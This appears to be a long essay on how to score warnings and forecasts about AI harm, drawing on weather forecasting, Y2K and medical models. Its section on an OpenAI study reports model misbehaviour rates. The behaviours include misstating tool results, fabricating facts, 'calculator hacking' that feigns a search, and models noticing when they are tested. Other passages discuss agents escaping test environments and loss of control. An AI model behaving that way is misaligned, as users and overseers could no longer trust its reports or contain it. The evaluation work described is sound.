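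Whoever pays for a precaution may not bear the loss it prevents. If $15 million of the $20 million in damage would fall on customers, the developer would save only $5 million by preventing the breach, and its own threshold for acting would be 40%. It could then sensibly ignore a warning of a 30% chance of a breach, even though the public would want it to act. That is an argument for regulation or liability, and doesn't mean the warning was wrong.

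False alarms can also do harm beyond the expense of the immediate precaution. Israel's chief of staff lost credibility after his false alarm in May 1973, and people who have taken shelter for several false alarms may ignore the next warning. This harm is hard to put into dollars, but it belongs in C. The rule also works badly when L is enormous. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the precaution costs $1 billion, a probability of 0.01% is enough to justify the precaution, and nobody has a record long enough to show that their estimates of 0.01% are accurate.

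Peirce had a version of this idea in 1884, when his paper on Finley included a formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first attempt to calculate the economic value of weather forecasts.

### Luck and selection

If enough people make predictions, some of them will look like prophets. Suppose 100 commentators each have a 10% chance of being right on each of three independent questions. A particular commentator has a 0.1³ = 0.1% chance of getting all three. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

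1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If 1,000 commentators each issue three independent warnings, and each warning has a 10% chance of proving right, there is a 63% chance that at least one commentator gets all three right. With only 100 commentators, there is a 94% chance that someone gets at least two right, which is probably enough to earn that person favorable press coverage after an incident.

A run of successes is still evidence of skill. Suppose one of the 100 commentators is a real expert with a 50% chance of being right on each question, and so a 12.5% chance of getting all three right. The other 99 would average 0.099 perfect records between them. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that someone is the expert from 1% to about 56%, which is a large increase but hardly enough to base a national policy on.

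A correct prediction of something extreme deserves particular caution. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are very rare, so people who take account of all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are sometimes right. Fang fears that "a procession of cranks" could win forecasting awards.

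The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Ninety careful forecasters each predict a crash in 10% of the years that have one and in 1% of the years that don't. Ten excitable forecasters each predict a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence. In a year with a crash, about nine careful forecasters and five excitable ones will have predicted it, so the excitable ones make up 10% of all forecasters but 36% of those who were right.

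None of this shows that the people who expected serious AI incidents had poor judgment. Denrell and Fang studied business and economic forecasts, and their argument applies when one striking success is all anyone knows about a forecaster. In the invented example, a few ordinary years would reveal which group was which, because the excitable forecasters would raise a false alarm every other year. A body that gave an unlikely incident a 10% chance also hasn't "called" it in their sense, and can be sensible.

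Forecasters can create a similar illusion by choosing which part of their record to show. In May 1884, Finley predicted tornadoes ten times in his forecasts for eight-hour periods and was right eight times. If he had published only those forecasts, his positive predictive value would have been 80% instead of 28%. In March, he had been right in 6 of 43 tornado forecasts. Luck alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the eight-hour forecasts in May may have been better, but his forecasts for 16-hour periods that month were right only 3 times out of 22.

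### Five warnings, or ten

For years, most evaluation bodies will have only a handful of resolved warnings, too few to estimate their accuracy precisely. The table illustrates this for a body whose warnings have come true 60% of the time so far. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate.

| Resolved warnings | Came true | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
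| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

Five warnings may be too few to show whether the body issuing them is almost always right or almost always wrong. Even a perfect record leaves a lot of doubt about its true hit rate. The 95% confidence interval starts at 48% after five hits out of five, and at 69% after ten out of ten.

Brier scores vary by chance just as much. Suppose a body correctly gives five independent events a 25% chance each. There is a 24% chance that none of them happens, which gives the body a good score of 0.06, and a 10% chance that three or more happen, which gives it 0.36 or worse. Readers who saw only the score might think the same body was an excellent forecaster in the first case and a terrible one in the second.

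Rankings based on only a few warnings are no more reliable. Suppose that 60% of one body's warnings come true in the long run, and 30% of a rival's do. After five warnings each, the rival has a 25% chance of having an equal or better record. After ten each, the chance is still 12%. A funder who moved money to whichever body had the better record after the first few incidents would quite often choose the less accurate one.

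These calculations assume that the warnings are independent, which is optimistic. Ten warnings about ten models from the same developer may all depend on whether one safeguard works. If it fails, all ten could come true, even though the body was right about only one thing. Scorers should group such warnings before calculating an interval, and publish the number of groups as well as the number of warnings. They should also report on a fixed date each year, because a body that can choose when to publish its record will tend to do so just after a success.

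## How can a warning be scored if it prevented the harm?

A warning that leads people to prevent a harm can leave the same record as a false alarm, because in both cases a warning was issued and no harm followed. Suppose an evaluation body warns in March that a developer's new agent will break out of its test environment by September. The developer rebuilds the environment, and the agent never gets out. The warning was correct and useful if the agent would have broken out of the old environment, but if it wouldn't have, the developer wasted money on the rebuild. A simple count of hits and false alarms would record a false alarm either way.

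Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. A government that expects an attack may mobilise its army, and the enemy may notice and call the attack off. No attack came in the months right after the Israeli chief of staff's warning in May 1973, but that alone couldn't show that he had been wrong. The evidence needed to settle such a case is in the enemy's plans, which usually stay secret.

In medicine, successful treatment can make a useful risk model look worthless. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that if doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works, some of the predicted events won't happen. For example, a model might sort 200 patients into 100 at high risk, of whom 30 would have a heart attack, and 100 at low risk, of whom 10 would. Its AUROC is 0.66. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that cuts their heart attacks from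 30 to 10. Both groups now have the same rate, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than chance, even though the model helped prevent 20 heart attacks. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw such a model.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

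Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if it influences the thing it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this influence invalidated economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that three other scholars argued a forecaster could in principle allow for this reaction. If small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome, some forecast will match the outcome it causes.

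Such a forecast may not be the best one, as an invented example shows. Of 100 similar AI models, 40 will have a breach if nobody warns the developers. If an organization publishes a probability of a breach, the developers test more when that probability is higher, and each percentage point in the forecast cuts the risk by 0.6 percentage points.

| Published probability of a breach | Breaches per 100 models |
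|---|---|
| No warning | 40 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 16 |
| 60% | 4 |

The forecast of 25% is perfectly calibrated. The forecast of 40% is the true risk without a warning and leads to nine fewer breaches than the calibrated forecast, but it looks like a large exaggeration because only 16 models have breaches. A body that cared only about calibration would publish 25%, while one that cared only about preventing breaches would publish 60% or more, at least until developers stopped believing it. Perdomo (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showing that forecasters can always find accurate predictions of social events, however people react to the predictions, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

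Perfect calibration can be a sign that a prediction was useless. In their mathematical model of treatment decisions, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a risk model stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if the doctors don't change anyone's treatment or the changes don't affect outcomes. Similarly, if an organization says that 40% of certain AI models will have breaches without further precautions, and 40% then do, its estimate was good but its warning probably didn't help anyone.

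### Warnings that come true because people believe them

Predictions can also cause the harm they describe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will live another six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner as a result, so the model's predictions still look good.

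*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this can get worse over time. A model gives a patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital withholds a machine that oxygenates the blood because the chance is below 10%. The patient dies, and when developers retrain the model on such deaths, it predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

A warning about AI could also help cause the harm it predicts. If a body warns that one company is about to release a powerful agent without proper testing, a rival might rush out its own agent, and the first company might then hurry to keep up. A body could also describe a weakness in so much detail that attackers exploit it. Both warnings would count as hits, so the adjudicator should mark any hit that the warning may have helped to cause.

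### The year 2000 computer fault

The best-known dispute about a warning that may have worked concerns the "millennium bug". Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900, and experts warned that systems around the world might fail together on 1 January 2000. Americans spent about $100 billion on preparations, and rough estimates put worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion. Little went seriously wrong. A forum post, *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, treats the episode as a model for preventing AI disasters, while sceptics think most of the money was wasted.

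Engineers found real Y2K faults. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, lists many of them, partly from his experience leading Deloitte's international consulting on the problem. Without repairs, Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. In Sweden, a nuclear reactor shut down when staff set its computers' clocks forward in a test. The repairs missed some faults. A program used in nine British hospitals got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome.

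The sceptics' best evidence comes from places that made few repairs. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, pointed out that Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999 and that Eastern European countries did almost nothing, yet none of them had serious trouble. Quiggin, an economist who had published doubts before 2000, thought most organisations could have fixed faults as they appeared.

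The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen the preparations, admitted finding the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) suggests that foreign organisations had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than people realised, and that many had staff ready to run systems by hand. Latecomers also benefited from tools others had paid to develop. According to Thomas, these tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies.

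Italy is a poor example of what happens when nobody prepares for Y2K. Figures quoted by Thomas put its spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that large Italian companies didn't ignore the problem, though their government was less publicly active. Still, the comparison is evidence against the view that only an effort on the American scale could have prevented disaster.

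Missing reports make all these comparisons less reliable. The Senate committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to disclose failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many there.

The people responsible also had little reason to find out who was right. Quiggin argued that officials who recommended repairs could always credit the repairs if nothing happened, while anyone who recommended waiting risked the blame for every failure. He recalled in *Y2K* that when the day passed quietly, "everyone claimed victory". Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its official account was a 17-page report with no attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

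Dividing the warning into separate claims resolves part of the dispute. Tests proved that many programs would have mishandled the year 2000. The chips built into machinery turned out to be much safer than expected. The Senate committee reported that their predicted failure rate fell from 2–3% to 0.001% after testing in late 1999. Nobody has shown that society would have been severely disrupted without the repairs, and Thomas, who defends them, accepts that suppliers and consultants somewhat exaggerated the threat. The committee's view that the spending was justified is a different kind of claim because it rested on what people knew in 1998 and early 1999.

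### Finding out what would have happened

A body can make a heeded warning easier to score by giving two probabilities of harm, one if nobody changes anything and one if the developer takes a specified precaution. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, recommend this for medicine, where a patient deciding about a treatment needs to know the risk with and without it. They describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die, probably because hospitals had given such patients intensive care. Sending them home as "low risk" could have killed some of them. Similarly, a body that estimates a 5% chance that an agent will cause a breach should say which safeguards it assumes will stay in place.

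If a body gives a 40% chance of a breach without extra monitoring and 10% with it, and the developer adds the monitoring, scorers can check only the 10%. They can check 40% forecasts against cases where developers didn't add monitoring, but those cases may differ in other ways. Van Geloven and colleagues mention a New Zealand model that gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes blood pressure medicine and 11% if she doesn't. The higher figure doesn't show that the medicine raises her risk, because doctors prescribe it mainly to people who already have high blood pressure. Developers may likewise add monitoring mainly to the models they worry about most, which would make monitoring look harmful.

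Random assignment would avoid this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, can see a model's predictions. An evaluation body could randomise which developers receive its minor warnings first, but there are few developers, and it would be wrong to withhold a serious warning from any of them. Recording warnings without sending them, as hospitals do with new alarms, would also mean withholding serious ones.

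Sometimes a fair comparison arises by accident. At 3 p.m. on 1 November 1992, a clock fault in Tandem computers disrupted a bank's cash machines in New Zealand. Neumann (2000), in *Computer-Related Risks*, describes how similar failures followed in one time zone after another over the next four hours, until engineers found a fix. They found it before 3 p.m. in Europe, which avoided the failures. Because the same fault had already struck other places at the same local time, this is much better evidence of prevention than an absence of failures would be on its own.

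Testers can also create the comparison themselves. A developer that fixes an agent after a warning could keep a copy of the old version for outsiders to run repeatedly in a sealed environment. If the old version breaks out in 38 of 100 runs, a forecast of 40% looks accurate. But a sealed environment may differ from the real one, and a fault may do less damage than people fear. When Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to the end of 1999, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. The test proved the fault was real, but someone could probably have forced a door. Near misses have a similar limitation, since an agent that got past two barriers might still have failed at the third.

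Scorers need a dated record of what people did in response to the warning. For example, at the end of 1996, software that couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year shut down an aluminium smelter in New Zealand and caused more than NZ$1 million of damage. Thomas quotes a 1999 report that staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, where the time is two hours behind, heard about the failure and used a manual override to prevent it there, saving millions of dollars. But Neumann writes that the same problem occurred in Tasmania two hours later. Perhaps the computers failed there too, but the staff prevented the damage. A log from that night could settle the matter, but without one the savings are unverified.

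### When a body may claim prevention

Without a rule, a body could claim that every warning not followed by an event had worked. The body should get credit for preventing a harm only if it meets four conditions.

1. It registered the warning before the developer responded, and said what would happen if nothing changed.
2. Dated records show that the developer made a relevant change because of the warning, before the deadline.
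3. The failure occurred in tests of the unchanged system, or at a comparable organisation that had not acted.
4. An outside adjudicator agrees that the change would have stopped it.

The adjudicator should decide beforehand how many test runs to do and how many must fail, because a system run often enough may eventually fail in almost any way. If the developer changed nothing and no event followed, the warning was a false alarm. If the developer made a relevant change but the other evidence is missing, the adjudicator should mark the warning "unresolved".

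For example, a body might have issued 20 warnings that have now expired. Events followed three of them. Developers ignored nine others, and nothing happened. They acted on the remaining eight, of which two meet all four conditions and six are unresolved. Under the rule, the body was right in 5 of the 14 resolved cases, or 36%. It could claim to have been right all 20 times only by counting the 17 warnings without events as successful preventions. If all six unresolved warnings were false alarms, the figure would be 25%, and if all six had prevented harm, it would be 55%. The register should include this range, because the 36% alone doesn't show the uncertainty from the unresolved warnings.

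The rule will deny credit to some bodies that deserve it. A developer may refuse to release its records, and nobody can rerun an attack that an enemy called off. Bodies may also come to prefer warnings about software faults, which are easy to test, over warnings about how people will behave. But a looser rule would be easy to abuse. If any change by the developer made a warning "unresolved", a body could avoid having a false alarm counted against it by persuading the developer to make a trivial change, such as updating a password.

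## How have recorded predictions about AI turned out?

Several groups have recorded predictions about AI and later checked them, though few of these predictions were warnings of harm. Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI models would do on tests. They overestimated some of AI's effects outside the tests and underestimated others.

### OpenAI's forecasts of its own model's behaviour

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave with real users. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide because they use prompts chosen to cause trouble, and models can often tell that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply.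 An automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, measured how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and they used that rate as the forecast. After the release, the same grader measured the same rates in real conversations.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as praise for extremists or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. To measure what happened, the researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

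They preregistered three hypotheses on OSF.

1. The simulation would predict the rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2.
2. It would also do better than OpenAI's older test prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These covered only nine of the 20 kinds.
3. No new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

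For the first two hypotheses they used a version of the logarithmic score. If a misbehaviour occurs in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Take "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 1.7 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, which is 21 times higher. The simulation's score is 0.00388 and the score for "no change" is 0.00332. "No change" was also too low, but by much less.

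The researchers averaged the differences in score over all the categories. To test whether an average could be luck, they reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how many combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did. For the nine categories with older test prompts, 24 of the 512 combinations did (p = 0.047), so the simulation beat the older prompts by a margin that luck would rarely produce. It did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66).

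The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

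In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would roughly triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results nearly cancelled out in the average, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remained. The scoring rule gives little weight to rare misbehaviour, so extremist content, with fewer than 5 cases per 100,000 replies, hardly affected the result.

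The forecasts were too low for 12 kinds of misbehaviour and too high for seven, and underestimates are the worse error for a warning system.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating "no change" in 8 of 11 such categories. This comparison favors the simulation, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and choosing only those that did guarantees that "no change" was badly wrong. The comparison with the older prompts is fairer. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where a rate changed that much. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older prompts in 7. But three of the older prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, where they had produced no unsafe replies from any of the models. The researchers also made the forecasts for two of the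 three releases retrospectively.

The third hypothesis held, since an automated audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. That conclusion depends on the audit being able to notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that it could is that a similar audit of simulated conversations with GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about by then. They also warn that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

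Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They say they have since fixed what they think was the main fault, so the next release should test the method better.

### The March forecasts and the April forecasts

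These results use forecasts that OpenAI's researchers registered on 20 April 2026, after the release. They had filed an earlier set on 6 March, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed the new set with the same categories, hypotheses and scoring rule. They say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

After seeing the real rates, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. They had miscalculated the estimates from the older prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it should have. The paper's main text gives only the corrected results, but an appendix gives all three stages.

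| Stage | Against "no change" | Against the older prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI had when it released the model did not convincingly beat either alternative, and they would presumably look even worse with the corrected figures. The April forecasts easily beat the older prompts before the researchers corrected their mistake, but only narrowly afterward. Williams and colleagues write that the corrected result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

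The team behaved better than most, publishing the weak March result and making corrections that made its own method look worse. If the team really hadn't seen the outcomes, the April forecasts are a fair test of whether the improved simulation works. But they came too late to test advance warning. By 20 April the public had been using GPT-5.4 for about six weeks, and the last of the conversations being forecast had taken place 25 days earlier. An official deciding in early March whether the model was safe to release would have had only the March figures.

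Even the March date has a small discrepancy. The measurement window was supposed to open seven days after the release, and it opened on 12 March, which puts the release on 5 March, a day before the registration that should have come first. A difference between time zones might explain this, but a register should record the hour as well as the day.

Outsiders can't check the real rates, because the conversations are private and OpenAI's own model did the grading. But they could make their own forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, but 64% of the time they still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. An evaluation body could register forecasts like these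 before each release and then ask the developer to publish the real figures.

### Forecasts of test scores

Other forecasters have predicted how capable AI would become. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. AI Digest analysed the answers with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table compares the median forecasts with the results.

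| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
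| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were close on most of the tests, and their largest error was to underestimate the hacking scores. Some had thought developers would be reluctant to publish high ones. The respondents also predicted only about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern.

The survey also covered risk indirectly, by asking respondents how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk level in each of four areas during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The fourth forecast, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category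 from its framework in April.

Three-quarters of the survey's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, yet the group as a whole still underestimated the weapons category. Those who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later.

An older and larger exercise found the same error on AI, but to a greater degree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of these concerned AI's scores on academic tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts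 had given the actual results a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the experts had given 9% and the superforecasters 2%.

The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The four AI results also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, and should probably count as one surprise rather than four. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. OpenAI's simulation also failed to beat a rule of this kind. Such rules are hard to beat because most things don't change much in a year or two.

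Experts kept underestimating AI in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round of the institute's regular survey of AI experts, held between 20 April and 11 May. Experts were asked to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3.1 hours.

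### From test scores to real effects

A body that warns of harm needs to predict what people will do with AI, which forecasters have found harder than predicting what AI can do. The difference is clearest in biology, because researchers have asked experts about both.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

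The experts also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. AI now can, so by the experts' estimates the risk is five times as high. The outcome in a single year can't show whether 1.5% is right.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters made predictions before the results were in. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the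 internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI, while the 30 superforecasters predicted 16%.

Those percentages represent about five successful novices without AI and four with it. Such small numbers can't rule out a modest benefit, though they do show that 27% was much too high. Newer models may also help more than the ones in the trial did.

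These results differ from those of the AI Digest survey, where respondents had underestimated the danger of biological and similar weapons, because the two exercises used different resolution rules. The survey used OpenAI's decision to put its models in a higher risk category, which a careful company may do before anyone has shown that novices can use them to make a weapon. The trial counted how many novices succeeded. A warning in early 2025 that AI would soon help novices with dangerous biology could therefore count as a hit under the survey's rule and a false alarm under the trial's.

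Experts also expected too much of AI in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and even after finishing they believed they had saved 20%.

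The result soon went out of date. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the true saving was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The experts had received a detailed description of the first trial, which used early-2025 tools, and were still wrong about it. But the follow-up suggests that they were wrong more about when AI would save programmers time than about whether it would.

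### Forecasters who mark their own work

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The same people make and grade the predictions.

They do this more carefully than most pundits. They write each prediction so that it can be checked within about a year, never edit the wording, and publish a reason for every verdict. They also advise readers to treat the partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion". The success rate is 48% if partial verdicts count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. About one prediction in seven received a partial verdict across the earlier editions, compared with five out of ten in the latest.

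Even an impartial judge couldn't say whether a 48% hit rate is good, because the predictions have no probabilities and the authors deliberately choose unlikely events. A forecaster who got half of them right might be very skilled. The list also provides little evidence about warnings, since the authors classed only three of the first 59 predictions as being about safety. Two of those three were hits.

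Many of the predictions marked wrong came true after their deadlines. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. Its authors marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They accept that such predictions should count as wrong. Readers interested in foresight may still want to know about them, so a register could list them separately without changing the score.

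*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is harder to grade. It describes how AI systems that automate AI research could lead to a surge in capabilities and a loss of human control. Here too the forecasters have graded their own predictions, and the group also helped write the analysis of the AI Digest survey, which covers many of the same subjects. Because the scenario is a single connected story, the forecasters may think each step likely without expecting the whole story to happen. If half the steps come true on time, judges can call the story broadly right or say that it didn't happen, depending on their sympathies. Giving a separate probability for each step would prevent that argument.

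### Grading old texts when everyone knows the outcome

Few early writers on AI risk left a list of dated predictions. After the Hugging Face hack, Luke Muehlhauser tried to get around this by grading the claims in their prose. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, roughly how accurate or prescient each of four documents seemed, and which of its claims were most clearly false. The documents were a 2006 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation. Muehlhauser then told Claude to look for mistakes in its own findings, but he did not vet the assessments himself.

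Claude's verdicts sound balanced. On Omohundro, for instance, Muehlhauser's summary is that some of the drives he described have now appeared, but in a different kind of AI system than he expected. Claude also called Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient person in the 2013 conversation. But the verdicts could still be biased, because Claude knew what had happened by the summer of 2026. An old text contains hundreds of claims, many of them vague. A grader who knows about the hack will notice the passage about machines escaping control and interpret it in the way that best fits what happened, much as Fischhoff's students gave more weight to details that fitted the ending they had read.

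People who test AI models as forecasters face the same problem, because information about the outcome can leak into a model's answers when it "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of such tests, casts doubt on claims that AI has matched superforecasters when those claims rest on questions that already had answers.

The choice of texts is an even bigger problem. When there are many schools of thought, one is likely to look prescient by luck, and its books are the ones people remember and pick for grading. Muehlhauser's four texts all come from people who were discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Without texts from sceptics of the same period, nobody can tell whether this group did better than anyone else. Muehlhauser himself took part in the 2013 conversation, as did Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude, so neither the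 person who chose the texts nor the grader was disinterested.

A better exercise would start with texts chosen by a fixed rule, such as the 50 most cited works on the future of AI from before 2015. One group could extract every claim about the future, remove the authors' names, and mix in invented claims that say the opposite. If a grader finds a claim and its opposite equally prescient, the grades are worthless. This could show which writers made more true statements about AI, but not how confident they were or whether anyone could have acted on what they wrote.

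### Crying wolf

Critics of the AI safety movement say it has already issued too many false alarms. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who oversold generative AI gave the companies behind it far more power than they deserved. He thinks the melodrama also distracts from current problems such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and that the public may no longer listen when a truly powerful system arrives. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end.

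The critics have some evidence. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had already exceeded the computing threshold for that class with a model anyone could download, and no disaster followed. The laboratory trial with novices also suggests that many experts overrated a specific danger. The critics' best argument, though, is that warnings without a deadline can never count as false alarms, so people are right to ignore them if those who issue them risk nothing by doing so.

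Defenders reply that critics rarely quote a specific prediction of catastrophe that has failed. The best-known open letters of 2023 gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that year that AI might become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and nobody can call that wrong until 2043. Asking for a precaution also differs from predicting a disaster, and if a warning correctly gives a 10% chance of harm, the harm usually won't happen. When one writer asked on social media for a failed prediction of AI catastrophe that was specific enough to check, nobody supplied one. This is weak evidence, because most of the people who saw the request were probably sympathetic to the movement. Defenders can also point out that forecasters' errors about AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates.

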